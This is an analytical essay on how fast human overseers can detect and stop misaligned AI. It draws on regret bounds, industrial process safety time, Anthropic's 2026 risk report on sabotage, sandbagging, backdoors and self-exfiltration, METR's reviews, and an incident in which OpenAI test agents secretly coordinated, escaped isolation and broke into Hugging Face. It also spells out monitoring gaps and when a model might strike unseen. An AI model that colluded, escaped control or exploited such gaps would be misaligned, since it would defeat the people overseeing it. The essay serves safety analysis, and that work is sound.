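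*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes the construction behind this rate. If feedback always arrives nine decisions late, ten separate learners can take turns, and each receives its feedback before its next turn. Each learner makes *T*/10 decisions and has regret proportional to √(*T*/10), so their total regret is proportional to 10 × √(*T*/10) = √(10*T*).

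On this tighter bound, a developer who retrains ten times sooner reduces the long-run loss only about threefold. The maximum loss from a faulty model during any one delay still falls tenfold.

The gain also depends on where the difficult cases come from. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the cases, but only adds to it when the cases arrive at random from a stable source. A bank's payment system that serves customers with settled habits is close to the random case, so a slow update causes roughly a one-time loss. If fraudsters look for each new weakness and exploit it until the bank fixes it, the delay adds to the bank's losses with every weakness they find.

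### The gap in the argument for neural networks

The proof requires the loss function to be convex. A convex loss function is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that always moves downhill will approach the lowest point. The loss functions used to train neural networks are not convex, so a learner moving downhill may settle in a poor spot.

Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that without convexity no deterministic method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero. They recover the √*T* rate by randomly perturbing the costs that the learner minimises, but they assume it has access to an optimiser that finds nearly the best settings for all the past data. Ordinary training methods seem to do this reasonably well in practice, but this has not been proved.

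Christiano acknowledged this gap and replied that imperfect training would hold back an aligned model as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. That is plausible, but he assumes that a model can keep learning for as long as people keep retraining it.

Recent experiments cast some doubt on this. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on eight languages in rotation. The models trained on each language for 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) before switching to the next. After each full rotation, the researchers copied the model and measured how efficiently the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not in the main training.

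All the models eventually became worse at learning it. The two smallest began to decline straight after the first rotation, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before its decline began. Larger models therefore take longer to start declining, but this delay grows more slowly than model size. Leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, so the experiment doesn't show that they are near such a limit. It does suggest that retraining a model indefinitely may become less effective over time. A model that learns more slowly needs more examples of each fault, so *k* rises even if the developer's staff work as fast as before.

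### Why a faster AI cancels a faster overseer

Because *k* counts decisions, a developer's speed in hours is only half of it:

*k* = decisions per hour × hours needed for a correction

A model that makes 100 decisions an hour and takes 100 hours to correct has a *k* of 10,000. If the developer reduces the correction time to 10 hours, *k* falls to 1,000. If the next version of the model then works ten times as fast, *k* returns to 10,000. Running ten copies has the same effect as making one copy ten times faster.

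In notes on Christiano's proposal, awestover suggests one to three months as a typical retraining delay. A model that makes one decision a second would make about 5.2 million in two months. Keeping ρ*k* at 1% would then require limiting the damage from any single decision to about two billionths of everything at stake.

Corrections can be much quicker when a developer has an older version to return to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap late on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune in 2025 that the model clearly had "different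 goals than they want for it", which makes this a fairly ordinary case of misalignment.

A widely used AI model can make many decisions during a delay of only three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each of them had only one conversation a week, and a tenth of those conversations went to the new version, that version would have had about 21 million conversations in three days.

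Most of these conversations presumably did little harm. But OpenAI itself mentioned risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance, and for a person in crisis a single conversation may matter a great deal. Because ρ depends on the worst conversation, it could be large even if the average harm is low.

The company could also have avoided the delay altogether. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and user trials looked good. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting those results over the testers.

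### When the first mistake is one too many

The textbook's proof also requires a limit on the loss from any single decision. Without that limit, the first loss could be too large for the learner to make up for later. Mathematicians can assume the limit, but it may not hold in the setting where an AI system is deployed.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what happens when some mistakes can't be undone. It notes that most learning methods with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. In the paper's model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is the probability that no catastrophe ever happens.

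A low average risk per decision is not enough, because the chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply. Over *T* decisions, a learner with an average risk of 1/√*T* per decision would meet the ordinary √*T* standard. For a million decisions, that average is 0.1%, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout would be 0.999^1,000,000, which is effectively zero. The total risk has to approach zero, not just the average. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets the same target, and notes that the key is to choose the method's parameters according to the total number of decisions. In effect, a learner that will operate for longer has to be more cautious from the first decision.

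Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, the learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation usually applies to similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's. The mentor in this model intervenes before the decision, so the speed of retraining doesn't matter.

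Buhl and colleagues similarly conclude that, in a high-stakes setting, their own proposal could not rely on retraining the model during use. The developer would instead need evidence, before deployment, that the model was not merely pretending to be aligned.

### Stopping an act in time

An overseer who tries to stop a harmful act has to beat a deadline. The intervention prevents the harm only if

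response delay < time to harm

If all the harm happens at one moment, a response can prevent it only by coming before that moment. Many acts cause harm in stages, though, and a late response can still prevent the later stages. How much an overseer gains by responding in 30 minutes instead of 60 depends on how the harm is spread over the hour.

| How the harm grows | Damage with a 60-minute delay | Damage with a 30-minute delay | Reduction |
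|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, one unit a minute | 60 units | 30 units | Half |
| Doubling every ten minutes, starting from one unit | 64 units | 8 units | Seven-eighths |
| All at once, at minute 20 | Everything | Everything | None |
| All at once, at minute 45 | Everything | Nothing | Everything |

An agent that copies customers' records to a public website at a constant rate does steady harm. Stopping it a minute sooner protects the same number of customers, whether the overseer is already quick or very slow.

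Harm can double repeatedly when it spreads by itself, as a malicious program does when every infected computer infects others. The first improvements to a slow response then prevent far more damage than later ones. If the damage starts at one unit and doubles every 10 minutes, reducing the delay from 60 minutes to 50 prevents 32 units of damage, while reducing it from 20 minutes to 10 prevents only two. Doubling stops once there is nothing left to damage. If the program starts on one computer in a network of ten and spreads at the same rate, it infects all of them after about 33 minutes. An overseer who responds in 30 minutes instead of 60 saves two of them, but one who responds in 35 saves none.

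When harm happens all at once, faster intervention helps only if it gets the overseer in before the deadline. If a fraudulent payment becomes final at minute 45, reducing the delay from 60 minutes to 46 achieves nothing, but reducing it to 44 saves the whole sum. In practice, the overseer often doesn't know when the deadline is. If the payment is equally likely to become final at any time in the first 90 minutes, an overseer who needs an hour to intervene will be in time in a third of cases, and one who needs half an hour will be in time in two-thirds. Across many such cases, each minute saved prevents about the same loss on average, even though it makes no difference in most of them.

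Harm can also grow at a different rate from the act that causes it. If an agent deletes 50 backups at a steady one a minute, the company loses very little until the last one is gone. At minute 49, an overseer counting the deleted backups might still think the damage was minor.

### The slowest stage

Speeding up one stage of the response can save no more time than that stage takes. If a team needs 50 minutes to notice a problem, eight to decide what to do and two to shut the agent down, an instant shutdown would reduce the total from 60 minutes to 58. Halving the time to notice would reduce it to 35.

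If the harm is steady, the instant shutdown prevents about 3% of the damage and quicker noticing prevents about 42%. If the harm doubles every ten minutes, the instant shutdown prevents about 13% and quicker noticing about 82%. Instant shutdown therefore does little for a team that learns of the problem an hour late, and cutting a person's reaction time by seconds does even less.

The exception is sudden harm that would occur at minute 59, which saving those two minutes would prevent. But a team can't know the timing in advance, and the same effort spent on noticing sooner would cover that case and many others. Even after the team halves its noticing time, noticing is still by far the longest stage, at 25 of 35 minutes. The team would gain most from faster decisions only once noticing takes less than eight minutes.

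### Process safety time

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries have an established form of this test. They call the time available the process safety time, which runs from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, bases its definition, *Process Safety Time*, on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. According to a note to the definition, the safety system should be fast enough to prevent the event even under the worst conditions.

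Another part of the standard, quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, defines the period as ending when the protective action "has to be completed". The two endings can differ by several minutes. If a vessel will burst ten minutes after its cooling fails, and its pressure keeps rising for two minutes after a valve cuts off the supply, the valve must be fully closed by minute eight. Time to harm works the same way, and it may run out before anyone sees damage.

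The safety system cannot use all eight minutes either. It reacts only when a measurement reaches a set limit, the trip point, and *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, counts only the time after that as available for the response. If the pressure reaches the trip point at minute five, three minutes remain. The engineers could set a lower trip point to gain time, but the system would then shut the plant down more often when nothing was wrong.

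Response-time figures can leave out the time before a sensor or alert is triggered. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, defines *safety function response time* as the longest time from the activation of a sensor until the equipment reaches a safe state, even if parts of the safety system fail. This definition is demanding, but it doesn't count any time before the sensor activates. A company that reports how quickly its staff respond to alerts about AI agents similarly leaves out everything that happened before the alert.

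Engineers also have to turn the total into requirements for particular pieces of equipment. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, an engineer who is helping to draft industry guidance called the definition of process safety time only partially helpful for this, so the drafting group has added a "maximum equipment response time". An AI developer could divide its time in the same way, because a team that knows only the total can't tell which part of its system is too slow. If the time to harm is eight minutes, the developer might allow four for a monitor to raise the alert, three for a person to decide and one for the shutdown.

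A successful response also has to be defined in advance. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the process-industry version of the standard, covers systems that bring a process to a safe state or keep it there. In a safe state, people can leave the system halted without the halt causing harm. Analog Devices notes that stopping a large electric motor usually puts it in a safe state, but not a motor that keeps an aeroplane in the air.

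Engineers can calculate how fast a pressure vessel heats up, but an AI agent, unlike a vessel, may find a faster route to its goal. A new version of the model may also work several times as fast as the one the developer tested. Developers therefore have to measure the time to harm repeatedly.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) examines the year's security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It proposes that developers compare the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time that alerts and stops take under a realistic workload, including when several agents are running at once. If the agent can act first, the control has to pause it before the consequential action, because monitoring afterwards cannot prevent the harm.

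Raftari is right to use the shortest time, because averages can be misleading. A team that responds in ten minutes nine times out of ten, and in three hours the tenth time, averages 27 minutes. If the harm takes 30 minutes, the team looks fast enough on average but responds too late in one case out of ten.

Because the number of tests is limited, an agent may later cause harm sooner than it did in any of them. If a developer runs an agent 20 times and the fastest run causes harm after 12 minutes, the next run has about a 5% chance of being faster. The chance that at least one of the next 100 runs will be faster is about 83%, even if neither the agent nor its task changes. A response designed to take just under 12 minutes will therefore probably be too late in at least one of those runs.

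### Harm that nobody recognises

All these calculations depend on somebody eventually recognising the harm. Christiano warned in 2021 that a situation could be very dangerous even if every decision were low-stakes. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change to its infrastructure or government had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, which would give people plenty of time to object to each piece. But if they could not understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still get steadily worse without a sudden takeover.

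The √*T* limit applies only to the costs that developers use to train the model. If the people who judge the model's decisions consistently overlook some small harm, training won't teach the model to avoid it, and the losses grow in proportion to *T*. Suppose that one such change a day removes 0.02% of whatever people value in an institution. Nobody would notice the loss on any given day, but it would compound to about 45% after 3,000 days, a little over eight years. An overseer who could reverse any change within a minute would not prevent this, because they would not notice any change that needed reversing.

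This differs from a puzzle that awestover raises about Christiano's definition. A catastrophe might require 100 preconditions, none of them harmful by itself. Awestover wonders whether each should count as harmful, or whether the case belongs under high stakes. Christiano's way of measuring harm points to high stakes. The first 99 steps do almost no harm if every later decision is aligned, because an aligned system would not take the last one. The hundredth step does all the harm, so ρ is enormous. The gradual case has no such decisive step, so an overseer who waits for one before intervening will never intervene.

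One possible remedy is to check the overall result instead of the individual steps. An auditor doesn't need to understand every transaction to see that a company has less money than it should. This can work when people can measure the outcome reliably and the AI cannot influence the measurement. It helps much less when the outcome is hard to judge, such as whether a body of research is sound or whether officials still make their own decisions.

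Buhl and colleagues try to improve the judgment of each step. In their proposal, two AI systems debate whether an answer or action is right, and training rewards them based on a simulated human judge's verdict. The researchers expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training. Systematic errors, such as a bias many people share, would not cancel out, and a model could learn to exploit them.

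They also acknowledge that debate about single actions may miss errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful". They warn that an AI adviser might persuade its developers to give it more powers, and that people who rely on it too much might become worse at their own work. Both would gradually lengthen the response delay, because the people meant to notice a problem would be less able to recognise one, and the system could do more before they stopped it.

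## Harm that takes many attempts, and the chance of catching one in time

Some harm requires an AI system to misbehave many times, and each attempt gives its overseers another chance to notice. Anthropic relies heavily on this in its August 2026 risk report to argue that people would intervene in time, and its argument is the most developed one made public. The argument concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

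### Eight pathways

Anthropic uses "misalignment in high-stakes settings" narrowly, to mean a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic called this threat "sabotage" in its February 2026 report.

The August report lists eight pathways, which fall into four pairs. A model could weaken safety research by holding back effort across many tasks (sandbagging) or by undermining particular projects. It could help a future misaligned model by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning future training data. It could escape control by copying itself to outside computers or running unauthorised copies inside the company. It could also interfere with research at other large AI developers or decisions by major governments.

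These pathways differ in how many times a model must misbehave to cause harm. It would need to copy itself out only once, but it would have to do poor work thousands of times to slow down a whole field of research.

Anthropic claims that the list is sufficient for judging the risk. Mowshowitz finds it useful but not sufficient, because Anthropic wrote the list itself and then explained how it had dealt with each item. He argues that success with those eight items is weak evidence that Anthropic could cope with a ninth that nobody had thought of. He compares this to testing a system on the examples its makers used to build it.

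### Three factors

Anthropic defines risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after allowing for whatever safeguards and intervention prevent. It divides this total by type of misalignment, and breaks each part into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think its models have it, as with the recklessness in the security tests. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic's ratings are roughly as follows:

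| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Fairly low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

It separately judges the risk to be low from pathways outside the list, and from misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose.

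Suppose there is a 2% chance that a certain kind of misalignment exists, that it would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody intervened, and that 10% of this harm would get past every safeguard. The risk is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2 units. Faster intervention mainly reduces the share of harm that gets past the safeguards, and halving that share would halve the risk.

Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. The unmitigated share is particularly easy to get wrong because it is a share of the harm rather than of the incidents. Suppose overseers stop 99 incidents that would each have caused one unit of harm, and miss one that causes 901 units. They have stopped 99% of the incidents but prevented only about 10% of the harm.

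### Why repeated attempts favour the overseer

Anthropic expects the unmitigated share to be low mainly because it thinks a model that acted harmfully would probably do so many times, and that many of these attempts would be monitored. It thinks it would probably notice at least one of them, and would then probably prevent the catastrophe.

The middle of the chain can be written as a formula. Let *n* be the number of attempts, *m* the share of them that fall where monitors are watching, and *p* the chance that somebody notices a monitored attempt. A single attempt then escapes notice with probability 1 − *mp*. If the attempts are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *mp*)^*n*, so

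chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − *mp*)^*n*

If monitors cover 80% of attempts and somebody notices half of those, *mp* is 0.4. The chance of noticing at least one attempt is then 40% if the system makes one, 78% if it makes three and over 99% if it makes ten. Mediocre monitoring is therefore enough against a system that has to act often, but very poor monitoring is not. If *mp* is only 0.02, ten attempts give an 18% chance, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%.

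Anthropic applies this argument only to harm that people can still reverse and to models working inside the company. Anthropic also excludes widespread sandbagging, which may involve no distinct act to catch, since a half-hearted answer looks much like a poor but honest one. Mowshowitz agrees that deliberate sandbagging would probably come to light eventually. He is less sure that people would detect a model that lacks motivation. He thinks this clearly happens to some extent, though not yet enough to be a serious problem by itself.

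The assumption that a model would try many times fits a reckless model better than a patient one, and pervasive misalignment better than context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz points out that a context-dependent model might misbehave only when it is confident that it is not in a test, or when it has a lot to gain. Such a model would make few attempts, and would make them when it had most reason to think that nobody was watching, so *n*, *m* and *p* would all be low.

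The last step is for people to act on what they notice. Anthropic writes that it believes mitigating hidden backdoors should be possible and that it "would invest the resources necessary if required". Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to commit in advance to what would trigger this work and what it would involve.

### When every attempt slips through the same gap

The formula assumes that monitors' chance of catching each attempt is independent of whether they caught earlier ones. But if they miss one attempt for a reason that persists, they will probably miss the next one too.

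Suppose the model does all its work in one part of the company's systems, and there is an 80% chance that monitors cover that part. If they do not, it doesn't matter how often the model tries. Now suppose that it also uses the same method every time, and there is a 50% chance that the monitors can recognise that method at all. The chance of noticing at least one attempt is then:

| Attempts | All attempts independent | Always the same place | Same place and same method |
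|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% | 40% |

The average chance of noticing a single attempt is 40% in every column. But when the model uses the same place and method, its tenth attempt is no more likely to be noticed than its first. If *q* is the chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that all *n* attempts go unnoticed is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This is a convex function of *q*, so when *q* varies between models or methods, the average chance of escaping notice is higher than the chance calculated from the average *q*. Developers who report how often their monitors catch a single attempt have therefore not shown how often they would catch a model that keeps trying.

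Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. When it asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned the ones that worried the company. This is mildly reassuring, although a model that meant to exploit a weakness would have a good reason not to mention it. A staff member from METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also looked for weaknesses and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news but changed his mind after thinking about it more.

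Mowshowitz suggests that monitors should check a small random share of everything, however harmless it looks. A model could then never be sure that its misconduct would go unseen, and the checks would restore some of the independence that the formula assumes. If monitors randomly checked 1% of otherwise unwatched work and noticed half of the misconduct in it, the chance of catching a model would be about 5% after ten attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. Random checks therefore work well against misconduct that continues for months, but poorly against a model that needs only a few successes.

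Monitors may also flag an attempt without anybody recognising what it means. This is partly why Mowshowitz is sceptical of Anthropic's chain. The company already detects and tolerates a lot of minor misalignment, and he doubts that the dangerous kind would look clearly different. Suppose reviewers see 200 cases a month in which an agent bypassed a restriction to finish its task. If an agent bypasses the same restriction as part of a longer plan, its transcript may look like the other 200. For the formula to measure safety, *p* has to be the chance that somebody recognises what the act means, which may be much lower than the chance that a monitor flags it.

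### Catches that come too late

Noticing an attempt helps only if people can still prevent the harm. Much of Anthropic's monitoring examines agents' work afterwards instead of blocking it as it happens, so some delay is unavoidable, and it can be long. Anthropic did not find one intrusion from January 2026 until August, because its first search had missed a whole set of transcripts.

Suppose a model makes one attempt at noon each day for ten days, and the harm becomes permanent at the end of the tenth day. Each attempt again has a 40% chance of being noticed. If the response delay is six days, only the first four attempts can lead to an intervention in time, and the chance of preventing the harm is 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%. With a delay of three days, the first seven attempts can, and the chance rises to 97%. With a delay of nine days, only the first attempt can, and the chance falls to 40%.

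Faster intervention helps here, and it helps most when the response is already slow. Each day saved adds one more attempt that could be caught in time, which multiplies the chance of failure by 0.6. Reducing the delay from nine days to eight lowers the chance of failure from 60% to 36%, while going from two days to one lowers it only from 1.7% to 1%.

The attempts also have to be spread out enough to give the team time to intervene. If the model made all ten in an hour and the harm became permanent at the end of that hour, a team with a delay of two hours would be too late, and so would a team with a delay of six days, even if they noticed nearly every attempt.

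Late detection still has some value, because overseers who discover what one copy has done can stop others that have only started.

### When one attempt is enough

The monitoring in the example has only a 40% chance of catching a single attempt. Raising that to 99% would require an *mp* of 0.99, so monitors would have to cover almost all activity and detect almost every attempt within it. Even that may not leave a person time to respond if the act takes seconds.

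Anthropic therefore addresses irreversible threats separately. It thinks the most likely are a model copying itself out of the company and a model setting up lasting, unauthorised copies inside the company. It argues that it would probably detect either and limit the harm.

Mowshowitz finds this more convincing for unauthorised copies inside the company, because a model would have to do a lot to set up a deployment large and lasting enough to count. But he is not persuaded that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could contain the damage afterwards, and sees no reason to presume that the escape of Model 2 would be anything other than "quite bad". Once a copy is running on somebody else's computers, Anthropic can no longer switch it off, and would have to find the copy before anyone else could.

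This makes the argument from repeated attempts weakest where the stakes are highest. It works best against a model that has to corrupt a research programme a little at a time, over weeks, while people can still repeat the experiments. It is weaker against a model that needs only one success, though such a model may still fail many times first. If a model needs twenty attempts on average to copy itself out, overseers get repeated chances to catch it, provided they can see the failures. Good security can therefore help by making it usually take many attempts to succeed once.

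### What a clean record shows

Anthropic has not found severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, and it treats this as evidence that there is none. The formula supports this inference up to a point, because a model that had made many attempts would probably have been caught.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, and that a misaligned model would already have made ten attempts. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the monitors can detect this kind of misconduct and a 20% chance that they cannot. If they can, they would have had a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of the ten attempts. When the monitors have caught nothing, the chance that the model is misaligned falls from 5% to about 1%. But if it is misaligned, the chance that the monitors cannot detect its misconduct rises from 20% to about 98%.

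Mowshowitz makes essentially this objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, he argues, it has gone undetected, so Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it. He agrees with Anthropic that these models probably don't have it. The estimate of low risk then depends on that judgement, rather than on anyone's ability to intervene if it is wrong. Responding faster to alarms would not help, because undetected misalignment would not trigger one.

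The inference also depends on the models being bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published several assessments of this risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR each reviewed the report. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, both disagreed with parts of it but accepted its conclusion.

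Anthropic then promised a similar report for each clearly more capable model. Anthropic (2026) explains that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, to require risk reports covering all its deployed models.

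In August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its claims probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. It had also not yet examined the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the AISI exercise. Anthropic published its analysis of them on 23 October, ten weeks after the risk report.

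Mowshowitz thinks that "low" is the least Anthropic could have said, and leans towards "medium". He notes that the company rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total could hardly be very low. In the same report, Anthropic also retrospectively revised its February rating to "low". Mowshowitz adds that the words have no strict definitions, which makes the ratings partly a matter of impression. A reader cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the estimated risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

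Reading the arguments made him slightly more worried. He had assumed Anthropic would present the best ones it could find, and he had expected them to be stronger. He still considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely.

### METR's reviews

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had argued, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring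 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review, but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's check.

This agreement supports Anthropic's rating but gives little support to the argument that repeated attempts allow time for intervention. Limited capabilities reduce the expected harm, whereas monitoring and intervention reduce the share of it left unmitigated. If a more capable model could do ten times as much harm, a developer that had relied on its models' limitations would need much better oversight to keep the risk the same, cutting the unmitigated share from, say, 10% to 1%.

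METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It paid particular attention to "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

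If this is right, the first attempt may well succeed, and safety depends on people finding and removing the deployment before it can defend itself. Quick intervention would become less valuable if agents learned to spread their copies across many systems or restart them automatically, because overseers would then have to find every copy faster than the agents could replace them.

The summary also reports that monitors had a catch rate of more than 80% in artificial scenarios. At 80% per attempt, the formula gives a 99% chance of catching at least one of three independent attempts. But the rate may not hold outside those scenarios, and it doesn't show whether the missed attempts had something in common. The same summary reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's worry, since overseers who see so much ordinary cheating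 may struggle to recognize misconduct with a larger purpose.

METR excluded indirect ways agents might undermine human control. Its finding about rogue deployments therefore offers little reassurance about a model that stays within its authorized deployment and quietly distorts the work people give it.

The faster AI speeds up its own development, the sooner models may outgrow the limitations that keep the risk low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data than the October review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. At twice the pace, developers would have half as long to improve their monitoring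 and response before the next equally large gain in capability.

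## Noticing that something is wrong

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations. Both companies found out only after the agents had finished. Their staff acted within hours once they understood what had happened, so nearly all of the delay was the time it took to notice.

### From a sign to an understanding

Noticing misconduct takes four steps: the misconduct has to leave a sign, something has to record the sign, the record has to reach a person, and that person has to understand it. For example, when a shop's freezer fails at night, the temperature rises, and a logger stores the readings and texts the manager. The manager still has to realise that the cause isn't an open door, as it usually is.

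The total delay is the sum of the delays at each step, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose three of the steps work 95% of the time, but only one sign in five reaches a person. The chance that somebody notices a given sign is then 0.95³ × 0.2, or about 17%. Making the other three steps perfect would raise it only to 20%, whereas getting two signs in five to a person would raise it to 34%. A company may therefore gain little from improving its sensors if nobody reads the output.

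### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives many of the times to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Time zero in the table is 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first obtained confidential data from inside Hugging Face's systems.

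| Date | What happened | What people did | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Nothing | 59 days before |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw such access at about this time | 45 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a test and let the test continue | 14 days before |
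| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage that the agents had caused | They opened a security incident and took the affected service offline | 5 days before |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed | Staff had repaired the service and blocked known weaknesses | 4 days before |
| 13 July | The intrusion ended | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | 2 days after |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 8 days after |
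| 20 July | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face | It linked its own agents to the intrusion | 9 days after |

An agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in an internal software store asking any other agent to upload it. This first message looked harmless. The next day, other agents found notes like it and began to add their own. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart could now use the store to send each other messages.

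In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights this sighting and the alert a month later. On 27 June, the on-call staff recognised that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

Staff responded much more vigorously on 5 July. When they found that agents had taken control of the software store, they shut it down the same day, withdrew the agents' credentials and began repairs. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, even though the late-May team and the on-call staff had both seen it. They dealt with the compromised software, but the larger problem was a group of agents that kept looking for ways out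 and sharing what they found.

The repairs lasted about a day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 12:06 a.m. on 8 July agents were back on the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

Traffic on the board then became too heavy for people to follow unaided. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives figures from an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. About 1,200 agents posted 70,000 messages, and some 700 of those agents joined the attack. A person reading one message every ten seconds without a break would need eight days to read them all, and the intrusion would have been over by then.

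Some agents noticed the problem before any person at OpenAI did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." That agent and a few others withdrew, but OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion from any of them. An agent's refusal to take part has limited value as a safeguard if no person learns of it.

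### What a quicker reaction would have changed

OpenAI began stopping the tests 205 hours after the first breach of Hugging Face. The alert came after 199 hours, so noticing the problem took about 97% of that time. Deciding and acting took the other five and a half hours. That seems less slow given that the alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

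Stopping every test the instant the alert came would have prevented none of the harm to Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended almost six days earlier. If staff had made the link to Hugging Face sooner that weekend, the company would have learned sooner who was responsible, but the harm had already been done.

A faster reaction would have limited the damage to OpenAI itself. On 19 July, other agents were breaking into the company's research systems. By two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff could probably have prevented this by stopping the tests within two hours.

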